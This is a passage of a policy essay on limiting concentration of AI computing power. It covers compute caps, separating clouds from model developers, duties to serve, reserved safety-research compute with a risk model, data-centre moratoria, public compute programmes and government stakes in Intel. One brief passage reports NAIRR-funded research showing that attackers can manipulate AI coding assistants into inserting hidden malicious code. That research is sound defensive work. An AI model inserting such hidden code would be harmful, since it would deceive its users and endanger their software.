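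Supporters of the cap argued that a fixed limit is quick to apply and easy to predict. The FCC acknowledged these advantages but decided that the limit could block deals that would benefit customers, and that competition had become strong enough for it to judge each deal on its facts. It abolished the cap in rural areas too, although the evidence of competition was weaker there. Only 24 percent of rural counties had four or more operators with their own networks, compared with 86 percent in metropolitan areas.

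Case-by-case review would catch much less with compute than it did with spectrum. An operator could get more spectrum only through a licence that the FCC had to grant or transfer, so the FCC saw every increase. But Google can make or buy another million chips without anyone's permission. To judge each increase, a regulator would first need a law requiring companies to report large purchases and leases in advance.

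The FCC also warned that control of spectrum only partly indicated how competitive phone service was, and might indicate it even less if operators began leasing spectrum to each other. Companies already lease AI chips to each other, so control of chips is also a limited guide to competition in AI services.

### A 15 percent cap and a holder with 25 percent

Suppose a law caps each company at 15 percent of world compute. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the limit is 3 million. Google has about 5 million, or 25 percent, so it is 2 million over. The law could make it sell the excess, lease the excess to others, or stop buying until its share falls to 15 percent.

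| Measure | Google owns | Google decides the use of | When it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | 3 million | 3 million | After the sale |
| Leasing | 5 million | 3 million | Once the leases begin |
| Freeze on purchases | 5 million | 5 million | When the world total reaches 33.3 million |

Divestment is the most thorough of these measures and the hardest to carry out. The excess is larger than all the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so few buyers could afford it. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs, which run on Google's own software. A buyer might still depend on Google for updates and spare parts, and would then be less independent than the ownership figures suggest.

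Leasing is cheaper, but how much it reduces the owner's control depends on the terms of the lease. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity already goes to its cloud business. If all of that counted as its customers' capacity, Google's share would be about 12.5 percent, and it could comply with the limit without changing anything. It would still choose its customers and decide whose contracts to renew. Leased capacity should therefore count as the tenant's only if the lease runs for several years, Google cannot end it early, and the tenant decides what to compute. The law would also need a rule on partial ownership like the FCC's, since Google has invested in Anthropic, one of its largest tenants.

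A freeze would let Google keep its 5 million chips, which would fall to 15 percent of the total once everyone else's stock had grown from 15 million to 28.3 million. That would take about seven months if their stock tripled every year, or about three and a half years if it grew by 20 percent a year. A freeze is therefore attractive in a boom, but it would partly burden Google's customers, because Google could not expand its service to meet their demand.

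The cap also permits more compute as the world total grows. If the total rose to 60 million, a 15 percent cap would let Google hold 9 million, nearly twice what it had before the law. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep alternatives open for customers, but it makes very little sense if the aim is to keep any company from having enough compute to do something catastrophic. A fixed limit of 3 million would have the opposite fault, since it would shrink to 5 percent of the total.

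The FCC knew exactly how much spectrum there was, but nobody keeps a register of AI chips. If the true world total were 18 million, a 15 percent limit would be 2.7 million, and a company that had planned for 3 million would be breaking the law by 300,000 chips. A company could also exceed the limit without buying anything if a competitor retired old machines. A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing an official total once a year and giving companies until the next one to adjust.

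### Separating clouds from developers

A size limit would not stop a cloud company from competing with its own customers. SpaceX, for example, rents machines to Anthropic, develops the rival model Grok, and can cancel the lease on ninety days' notice. Structural separation would forbid a company that rents out large amounts of compute from also developing frontier models, so Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind.

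American law has used such rules before. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could overcharge other mines for transport. Lina Khan revived the idea for online platforms in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), two years before she became head of the Federal Trade Commission. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman extended it to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which treats chips, cloud services and models as layers of one industry and draws on utility law to propose rules for them.

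The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) that breaking up integrated platforms often destroys the efficiencies that made them useful to customers. He prefers requiring platforms to work with competitors' products or changing who makes decisions within them. His objection has some force for AI computing, because Google designs its TPUs and its models together, and two separate companies might do this less well.

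Separation is also easy to evade. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, as long as that company was genuinely distinct. If a law let Google keep its shares in a separate DeepMind, Google would have the same reason to favour DeepMind as it does now. Even full separation would not stop an independent cloud company from promising all its machines to one developer. Legislators would also have to decide whether a developer could buy chips for its own use, as Anthropic plans to. It would be sensible to allow this, since a developer that doesn't rent out computing capacity has no customers to treat unfairly.

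### Duties to serve customers

A duty of non-discrimination leaves companies intact but limits which customers they can refuse. The model is the common carrier, a business such as a railway or telephone company that must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, charge reasonable prices, and treat customers alike unless there is good reason not to. American mobile operators were common carriers, and the FCC listed enforcing their duties as one of the tools it would still have after the spectrum cap ended.

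Under such a duty, Google's cloud business could not charge Anthropic more than a similar customer merely because Claude competes with Gemini. A customer that suspected unfair treatment could complain to a regulator, which would compare different customers' prices, waiting times and contract terms. Google would keep its chips and income, and lose only the power to refuse or penalise a customer without good reason.

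A duty to share access is harder to apply when the service is scarce. Suppose a cloud company has 1 million chips and three developers ask for 800,000, 600,000 and 600,000. It could give each developer half of what it asked for, but the first might need all 800,000 chips at once for a training run, and next time all three would ask for twice as many. It could auction the chips, but the richest developer would probably get them. A regulator would have to choose a method, and any method would favour some developers over others.

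In *Is There a Role for Common Carriage in an Internet-Based World?* (2013), Christopher Yoo argues that duties to serve all customers work best for simple, uniform products whose technology changes slowly. Renting an hour on a standard chip comes fairly close to that, but access to a frontier model does not, because OpenAI can serve everyone and still give some customers a slower or more restricted version. It may have good reasons to do so, as with its most advanced cyber tools. The duty would therefore need an exception for listed dangers, and customers would need a way to appeal if they think the company has misused that exception.

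A common carrier has to treat its customers fairly, but owning equipment doesn't make a company a common carrier. Meta could therefore avoid the duty by not renting out its chips. To open up capacity that companies keep for themselves, a law would have to reserve part of it for outside users.

### Capacity reserved for customers and safety research

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes reserving almost all of a company's compute for specific uses. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. The company would keep its chips and most of its revenue, but could no longer decide how to divide its compute. The plan appeared a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier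 AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

Auditors with the access of a senior employee would check how the company divides its compute. They would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results of whatever it runs on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers may avoid testing the company's best systems if they then have to reveal how these work. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement works.

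Companies could also cheat on the share for customers. A friendly outside firm could rent the model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, the plan would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The AI Futures Project concedes that fixed shares gain most of the extra time early on, when the models are least dangerous. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional rule. In IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the government would encourage companies to move resources to customers or safety only after automated research had passed a defined threshold of risk.

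The plan also assumes that the US government could impose such rules almost immediately. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project blog that no existing statute mentions allocating compute, and that agencies have only the powers statutes give them. This objection is serious and probably means Congress would have to act first.

### Who should give up the compute

If a company has to do more safety research, the compute must come from serving customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan compares these two sources. Gan models one laboratory that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. After 18 months at full speed, its AI surpasses the best human experts. Capability research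 then ends, and the danger also ends in the basic version of the model.

Capability, F, grows at the rate

F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here x is the share of compute in capability research, and φ(F) rises tenfold as better models speed up the work. Because of the square root, and because K keeps growing, halving x delays the end only from month 18 to about month 22. Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

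S′ = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)]

where s is the share in safety research and σ is the rate of learning at the original 5 percent. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. The risk of catastrophe per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger from using a model of capability F, and k(F) × F′ is the danger from training a stronger one. More safety knowledge reduces both. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is 75 percent at full speed.

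A regulator wants to minimize this probability, but may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce the value of customers' service by more than 11.5 percent over the 18 months. That value is proportional to the square root of customers' compute. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, their share can fall from 45 percent to 45 × 0.885² = 35.2 percent. Safety research then gets 14.8 percent, almost three times its original 5 percent, but by the formula above, researchers learn only 36 percent faster.

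| Who pays | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full speed) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% | None |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Taking compute for safety research from capability research reduces the risk more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge time to accumulate. But it also delays the end of capability research, which would release half of the laboratory's compute. If customers could use all of that compute at once, they would lose so much from the delay that it would be better to take the safety compute from them directly. In the basic version, taking it from customers is better if they would end up with more than 63.5 percent of the compute. The last row of the table shows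 the best constant division when customers could use none of the released compute.

The timing of safety research matters more than the source of its resources. If customers bear the loss but most of the research is done early, the probability of catastrophe falls to 51.0 percent for the same loss to customers. What is learned early reduces all the later danger, and customers lose less when the models are still weak.

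Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends on how the laboratory already divides its compute. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent, it should give up the compute in any case, because a small cut then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute for extra safety work from capability research. This is plausible, but the other 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent.

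The model gives little support to any particular quota. Its starting risk of 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce that risk to 40 percent. Someone who doubts that safety research is that productive has no reason to accept the reductions in the table. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the division in which customers pay leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The model also includes only one laboratory, with no rivals that respond.

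An auditor could not yet enforce such a division. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety is based on approximate labels for one week. The White House Accord does not set a share for safety research.

### Pausing construction

A government can also limit the total by stopping new data centres. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. The halt would last until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation" and expressly lifts it, according to the bill text quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. That legislation would have to cover electricity bills, environmental harm, federal oversight of AI, and jobs lost to automation. To discourage companies from building elsewhere, the bill would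 also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*.

Most members of both parties rejected the proposed moratorium on AI data centers, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said it would give China the lead in AI, and an industry group predicted the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs. After Republican losses in the midterm elections, Senator Josh Hawley urged his fellow Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lose their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Congress had not passed one by mid-November.

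A moratorium would not reduce concentration. Companies that already own data centres would keep them, newcomers could not build any, and the shortage would let the owners charge higher rents. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, says that Sanders also wants the government to own half of the AI companies, and that a moratorium would reduce their value. That is probably true of developers that need to expand, but less clear for a company whose existing machines would become scarcer.

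Texas has gone further in practice, for different reasons. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's regulators to audit data-centre projects before letting any more of them connect to the main Texas grid. Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections. Large users had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres, in a state whose record demand is 91 gigawatts. The data centres' share is more than 200 times what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025, so developers will probably never build most of it.

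Texas's pause on new data centres applies to those of every size, including those that mine cryptocurrency. Developers must disclose their financing, public subsidies, expected power and water use, effects on neighbours, and who holds a controlling interest (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). Texas is collecting this information to protect the grid, but it is much of what a regulator would need to apply a cap on holders. The state will audit up to 300 projects, most of them proposed data centres (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026).

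The order set no deadline, and lawyers advised lenders to prepare for open-ended delays. *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) was still citing the order on 9 November. A pause without a deadline gives officials little reason to hurry and leaves developers unable to plan. The order also may not apply to projects in the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid, or to projects that generate all their own electricity, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A company rich enough to build its own power station could therefore carry on while smaller competitors wait for the audit.

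## Publicly owned computing capacity

Caps, duties to serve and building freezes all restrict companies that already hold chips. A government can instead add its own computing capacity without taking anything from them. A researcher whom Google turned away could then apply to a public facility. Policy writers call this a public option, a service the state provides alongside private ones, as public libraries exist alongside bookshops.

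A government can open a public computing facility without first settling whether Google is entitled to its chips, because no owner loses property. A strict follower of Nozick would still object, because taxpayers have to fund it. While chips are scarce, public purchases also leave fewer for everyone else, though existing programmes are too small to affect the large companies noticeably.

### Reasons for a public option

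*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveys nine governments' public AI programmes for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. Supporters of these programmes argue that companies neglect work that benefits many people but earns little, and that a public competitor would restrain a market with few sellers. Many governments also dislike depending on large foreign companies.

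The first and best-developed argument is that scientific knowledge is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A university therefore cannot charge everyone who benefits from its discoveries or recover what it spends on chips. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, conclude that governments should supply the compute. This is a good reason for a government to pay for researchers' computing, but not by itself a reason to own the machines, because the government could give researchers vouchers for Microsoft's cloud instead.

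Sitaraman and Parek argue that a government that outsources computing capacity to companies can start quickly, but may strengthen firms that already dominate the market and come to depend on them. Its officials also learn less about the technology, which makes them worse at negotiating the next contract. Two of the best-known public programmes, the American and the Indian, are outsourced in this sense, because they give researchers the use of machines that, in many cases, companies own.

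### Five programmes compared

The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It connects researchers with publicly funded supercomputers and with cloud time, model access and software from companies. A task force had recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion, but the pilot ran on agencies' existing budgets and company donations, according to the American Institute of Physics. One donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips (Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*), equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year.

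The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, GovExec (2026) reports, and the NSF is now making it permanent. In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The award pays for coordination, a website, training and user support. By comparison, Anthropic pays SpaceX more than $35 million a day in rent. NAIRR still had no permanent status in law that month, although senators had reintroduced a bill to grant it, according to MeriTalk.

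India's government lets private companies bid to supply chips and subsidises the users. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies, including Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, had won bids under the IndiaAI Mission by October. The lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per chip-hour, while users pay around ₹65, or roughly 70 US cents. If the two averages cover the same chips, the state pays about 43% of the price.

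The European Union's AI factories are built around supercomputers that the EuroHPC programme runs jointly for several states. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed up to five gigafactories, which would each have about 100,000 advanced chips and be partly funded by private investors. Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, and a smaller machine in Cambridge. In California, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, creates a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

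| Programme | Capacity | Public money | Users | Conditions | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | About 1,360 H100-class chips, older chips, company credits | $35 million for the operations centre; machines come from other budgets | About 900 research teams and educators | Open results, progress reports | January–September 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 45,000 chips of mixed types | ₹45.6 billion for compute (about $500 million) | 237 approved projects | About ₹65 per chip-hour; users keep their intellectual property | June–November 2026 |
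| EU AI factories | 15 sites and nine new supercomputers planned | About €7 billion for all of EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Free under EuroHPC; companies publish results | August 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | About 100,000 chips each, planned | Part of a proposed €20 billion fund | None yet | Not settled | 2025 |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 H100-class chips in Isambard-AI | £225 million for Isambard-AI | Researchers and small companies | Time awarded on application | July 2025 |
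| CalCompute (California) | None yet | None in SB 53 itself | Researchers and start-ups intended | Not settled | September 2025 |

The figure for NAIRR is the total number of the newest Nvidia chips listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), a guide for applicants. Researchers in another NSF programme share some of these chips. An older, higher estimate of about 5,000 H100s is still in circulation. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, based that estimate on about 29,000 graphics processors, which were on average about a sixth as fast as an H100. Most of them were probably in Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that was switched off in late 2024. NAIRR may therefore have less computing power now than when it began, though the company credits are hard to count.

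India's pool is the largest already running. If every chip in it were as fast as an H100, it would amount to 45,000 H100-equivalents, just under a tenth of the 470,000 at Amazon's campus in Indiana. NAIRR's 1,360 newest chips come to about 0.3 percent of that campus.

### How NAIRR allocates its machines

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university wants to test whether attackers could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden flaws. Dahan's guide describes what she would have to do.

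To be eligible, a project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation and be in the United States. Citizenship matters only for a few of the machines. An applicant who does not know how much computing she needs can request a start-up allocation, which gives her access to one machine for up to three months. Reviewers decide on these requests within two weeks.

For the full project she writes a proposal of less than three pages. About one page sets out the scientific goal, and another shows how she calculated the hours she wants. The rest covers technical support and her team. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* from the programme's first year set no upper limit on requests. She can apply at any time, and reviews take place about once a month.

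At least two reviewers then judge whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, is ready to start, and uses a feasible method. They also judge whether she needs NAIRR's resources, has justified the amount, and has a team with relevant experience. One common mistake Dahan lists is failing to show experience at a similar scale. Requiring that experience saves machine time, but it favours people who have already had access to large computers. The start-up allocation partly makes up for that.

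If the reviewers approve, a matching committee decides which machines she gets and may change the amount. Every organisation that supplies resources, including the companies, has a representative on the committee. She should hear within three months, and setting up her access takes another one to three weeks. She then has twelve months to use her hours. In return she must report on her progress, make her results openly available and let NAIRR publish her name and allocation.

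The matching committee is the weakest point of this procedure. An applicant can hide her proposal from the companies only if she asks exclusively for government-funded machines. A researcher who wants donated access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to look for faults in them has to show her plans to the suppliers, possibly including the company she is investigating. NAIRR could avoid this by accepting donations as a block and letting only independent scientists decide who uses them.

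Other programmes rank applicants differently. IT4Innovations, a public supercomputing centre in the Czech Republic, gives institutions' applications separate scores from 0 to 5 for scientific and computational readiness (IT4Innovations' *Evaluation Guidelines for Institutional and Community Access Applications*). The scientific score includes an institution's past projects and publications, which again helps established applicants.

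In India, start-ups, small businesses, researchers and government agencies may all apply for computing capacity, and larger requests get additional review. Singh describes a disagreement about whom to favour in *India's AI compute race*. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, fears that allocating capacity first come, first served would reward institutions that are good at writing proposals. He would give small basic allocations to researchers in areas such as safety and Indian languages, and more to start-ups that show results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few strong developers. The right choice depends on the purpose, because Subbarao's plan would support more independent research, while Balaji's would give India a better chance of producing a competitive model.

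Indian users may also have to give the government equity as well as pay a fee. In June, the government was preparing to take 1 to 2 percent of the start-up Sarvam in connection with its subsidised compute (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*). At the $1.5 billion valuation from Sarvam's latest funding round, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. A shareholding gives taxpayers part of the profit if the company succeeds, but unlike a duty to publish, it returns nothing to other researchers.

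### What users have achieved

Most of the published evidence is success stories from the agencies that run the programmes. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project much like the one above. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder and showed that attackers could manipulate coding assistants into adding malicious code while their output looked normal. A Cornell University team tested AI systems on images of knots and found that they did well at simple untying but worse as the knots became more complex. Other teams are training a model to recognise crop pests from 134 million captioned images, or using AI to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

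These are useful projects, and the first two are outside checks of a kind that developers have little reason to pay for. The NSF says that much of this work might otherwise have been difficult or impossible. It has not shown how much, which would require comparing these teams with similar ones that got no computing time. The NSF could do this by following up applicants who narrowly missed approval.

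Among the teams supported by India's government, Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and others have built speech, video and multilingual models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government also reports 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use at public institutions, but these came out of hackathons and innovation contests, so they are weak evidence of the chips' value.

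Users have so far asked for little of the Indian pool, which suggests that low prices do not create many teams able to use the chips. By August, the 237 projects had approval for 9.3 million chip-hours, which 45,000 chips could deliver in about nine days. Even if the state had paid the full H100 rate of ₹140 an hour, the bill would have been under 3 percent of the compute budget. A senior official told Business Standard that there was not enough demand in India and that suppliers would probably sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. By the end of 2025, the mission as a whole had spent about ₹2.8 billion of the ₹25.5 billion allocated for two years, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Parl panel flags delays and underutilisation of funds in AI, chip schemes*. The ministry said spending was low because the work was at an early stage.

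### Governing compute as a commons

People can agree that the public should fund compute and still disagree about who should write the allocation rules. One proposal is to treat compute as a commons and let its users write them. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without private owners or orders from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to AI. The community needs clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and match what members take to what they contribute, and a say for those affected in changing the rules. It also needs monitoring, penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, freedom to organise itself without government interference,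 and, in large systems, several levels of management.

Ostrom was concerned with resources such as fisheries, where it is hard to exclude people, so everyone is tempted to take too much. Compute is different because a data centre's operator can exclude anyone by closing their account. Garrido-Merchán therefore considers compute the layer of AI where a commons is hardest to sustain. The reason to organise one is to give users some power over whoever controls the accounts, rather than to prevent overuse of the chips.

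Several of the principles apply easily to publicly owned computing. NAIRR's rules already set clear boundaries by specifying which machines it offers and who may apply. It could cut a careless user's hours before closing her account, and give rejected applicants a quick appeal. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, thinks the principle of governing at several levels would suit a federation of public computing cooperatives. A university could then allocate small amounts of computing time itself and send only large requests to a national committee.

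Monitoring works only partly for public compute. A computing centre can count the hours each user takes, much as a fisherman can see his neighbour's catch, but the count doesn't show other users whether a model trained in those hours is dangerous. Matching what members take to what they contribute is also difficult, since academics need public compute because they have no chips of their own. The nearest substitute for contributing chips is publishing results.

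Existing programmes do worst on collective choice, which means letting users change the rules. Garrido-Merchán rates public compute initiatives as weak on this but strong on monitoring. NAIRR's new operations centre is to set up a user forum, where researchers could raise complaints but not vote on the rules. If they could vote, current users might keep newcomers out. Lovén argues that a public cooperative only moves the risk of capture from investors to the people who write the allocation rules. He adds that if the cooperative provides access to closed models, someone still controls that access, and he suggests requiring open models as well.

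### Too small for frontier training

The most common objection is that public facilities cannot train a frontier model. By a rough calculation, NAIRR's 1,360 newest chips would need about 14 months for a training run the size of GPT-4's, and every other user would have to wait. The resulting model would be years out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The calculation assumes that an H100 performs 400 trillion operations per second in training, about 40 percent of its maximum at the usual precision.

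India's first bidding round included 12,896 H100s, which together could finish the same run faster, in about 45 days. But they belong to as many as ten suppliers, and a training run needs its chips close together on a fast network. The models India has produced are smaller. EKA-1, released in November, has 26 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens (Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*). Assuming six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6 percent of GPT-4's total.

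A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in about three days, although it would still be less than half the size of Amazon's Indiana campus. Today's public research facilities are too small to compete with OpenAI because of their budgets, but governments could build larger ones. Their size is also a problem only if the aim is to compete with OpenAI. The researchers in Louisiana, for example, found a serious weakness in coding assistants without training a frontier model.

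### Suppliers, political allocation and ageing chips

Public facilities buy the same Nvidia chips as private companies, and often rent them from the same cloud providers. The developer of two other Indian models released in November, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, trained them on Google's TPUs. An Indian minister told parliament in March that graphics processors come mainly from one country (News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026)). A release by PIB, the Indian government's press office, gives the reason for the programme: elsewhere, a few corporations control advanced AI infrastructure and so decide who gets to innovate. Renting from Google or buying from Nvidia does little to reduce such corporations' control over India's access to computing.

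However, a public body depends less on suppliers when it owns chips than when it relies on cloud time. A cloud supplier can cut off access at short notice. In January 2026 Dahan listed Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's clouds as "On Pause" among NAIRR's resources. Chips in a public building keep working even if Nvidia refuses to sell more, at least until they wear out. This is the best argument for owning machines instead of accepting donations, and India has begun to act on it by ordering a government supercomputer for a data centre in Delhi.

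Political allocation is harder to prove. By March, government entities had 78 of IndiaAI's 190 approved projects, more than any other group. Start-ups and small companies had 46, and researchers had 27. That may reflect who applied, and the count does not show how many hours each group received. American officials influence research more openly, through NAIRR's list of focus areas. In 2024 the first priority was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". By 2026 the list also included scientific discovery and automation, and the deputy director of NAIRR's operations centre described its work as aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission for AI in science. Peer review keeps officials from rejecting a good proposal because they dislike its author, but it does not protect a proposal whose subject is missing from the list.

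Chips also age quickly. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that a chip is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. He would rather spend the money on data in Indian languages, which no foreign company will supply, because the cost of a given level of AI capability keeps falling without public help. NAIRR's equipment supports his point about aging, since it still includes 472 V100s, a 2017 chip about an eighth as fast as an H100. But falling costs over a decade do not help a researcher who needs a machine this year, when rental prices have gone up.

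Renting on short contracts can protect a government from being left with old chips, but India is moving towards longer ones. In its latest bidding round, the state will buy five years of time on 10,000 new chips and allocate it as applications arrive. At the earlier average price of ₹115 per chip-hour, buying every hour would cost about ₹50 billion, more than the mission's whole compute budget. Suppliers would have a guaranteed income, and taxpayers would bear the loss if demand stayed low or the chips became obsolete. A one-year contract that the state could extend would be safer, because so much of the existing pool appears to be unused.

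### Which claims a research facility satisfies

A modest public facility would largely meet the claim based on freedom of research, which is a claim to enough computing power to test what developers say. It would meet that claim better if the companies neither supplied its machines nor sat on its committee. The facility would also correct the market failure that Nagar and Eaves describe if its users published their results. Open publication would give the public something in return for its contribution to AI, although developers who trained on public text would pay no more towards the facility than other taxpayers.

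NAIRR does much less to reduce domination. It gives an alternative to an academic whom OpenAI turns away, but not to a company that has built its product on ChatGPT, because NAIRR isn't meant to serve that company's customers. For the same reason, it puts almost no pressure on private prices. Owners of large clouds would have to treat their customers better only if a public option sold reliable service to ordinary businesses.

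Public compute can help evaluators recognise a dangerous computation in a private data centre, if they are allowed to examine the model, but it gives no one the power to stop that computation. The operators of a public cluster large enough to train frontier models would also need a licence, from a body independent of the ministry that pays them.

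## Government shareholdings and nationalisation

A public computing cluster gives researchers another place to run their work, but OpenAI and Google still decide how the machines they control are used. A government that wants a say in those decisions, or a share of the profits, must get it from the companies, and it has four main ways to do so.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | What the owners keep |
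|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stake | Part of the income | All decisions and the rest of the income |
| Voting shares with board seats | Part of the income and a vote on major decisions | The remaining shares and votes |
| Emergency direction | Use of the capacity for a time, with power to choose customers or stop a computation | Title, and usually compensation |
| Full ownership | All five powers over compute | Compensation at most |

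*Soft nationalisation* is growing government control over private AI companies that stops short of full public ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer instead uses "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and "hard" for outright ownership. By his definition, a non-voting stake would be soft nationalisation even though it gives officials no control.

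Officials can also gain influence over a company without owning shares in it. The US government has no shares in Nvidia, but it takes part of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China. In November 2026 Nvidia's board forced out its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct. President Trump publicly urged the board to take him back, and it did so within two weeks. Nvidia said it was confident, based on input from senior officials, that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*.

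### The Intel and OpenAI stakes

In August 2025 the chip maker Intel agreed to give the US government a 9.9 percent stake. The Biden administration had already awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, to be paid as Intel met construction and production targets. Under the new agreement, Kasanmascheff explains, Intel received $5.7 billion at once, without having to meet those targets, and issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department. It set aside another 159 million shares, which it releases as the government pays it up to $3.2 billion for secure chip production. The department also received a warrant to buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

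These shares give the government little formal power. It has no seat on Intel's board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. The government generally has to vote as the board recommends, with exceptions such as votes that could endanger the funding agreement.

The way the government obtained the shares is more troubling. Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over business ties to China. Eleven days later the Commerce Department proposed exchanging the grants for shares. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* reports that, according to Intel's notes of a call, a department lawyer warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The notes emerged in a lawsuit by a shareholder who accuses Intel's directors of giving in to extortion.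 Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the deal released the remaining grants immediately. On either account, the government's leverage came from money it was holding back and from the president's attack on Tan. The government owned no Intel shares at the time, so a rule that its shares must be non-voting would not have protected the company.

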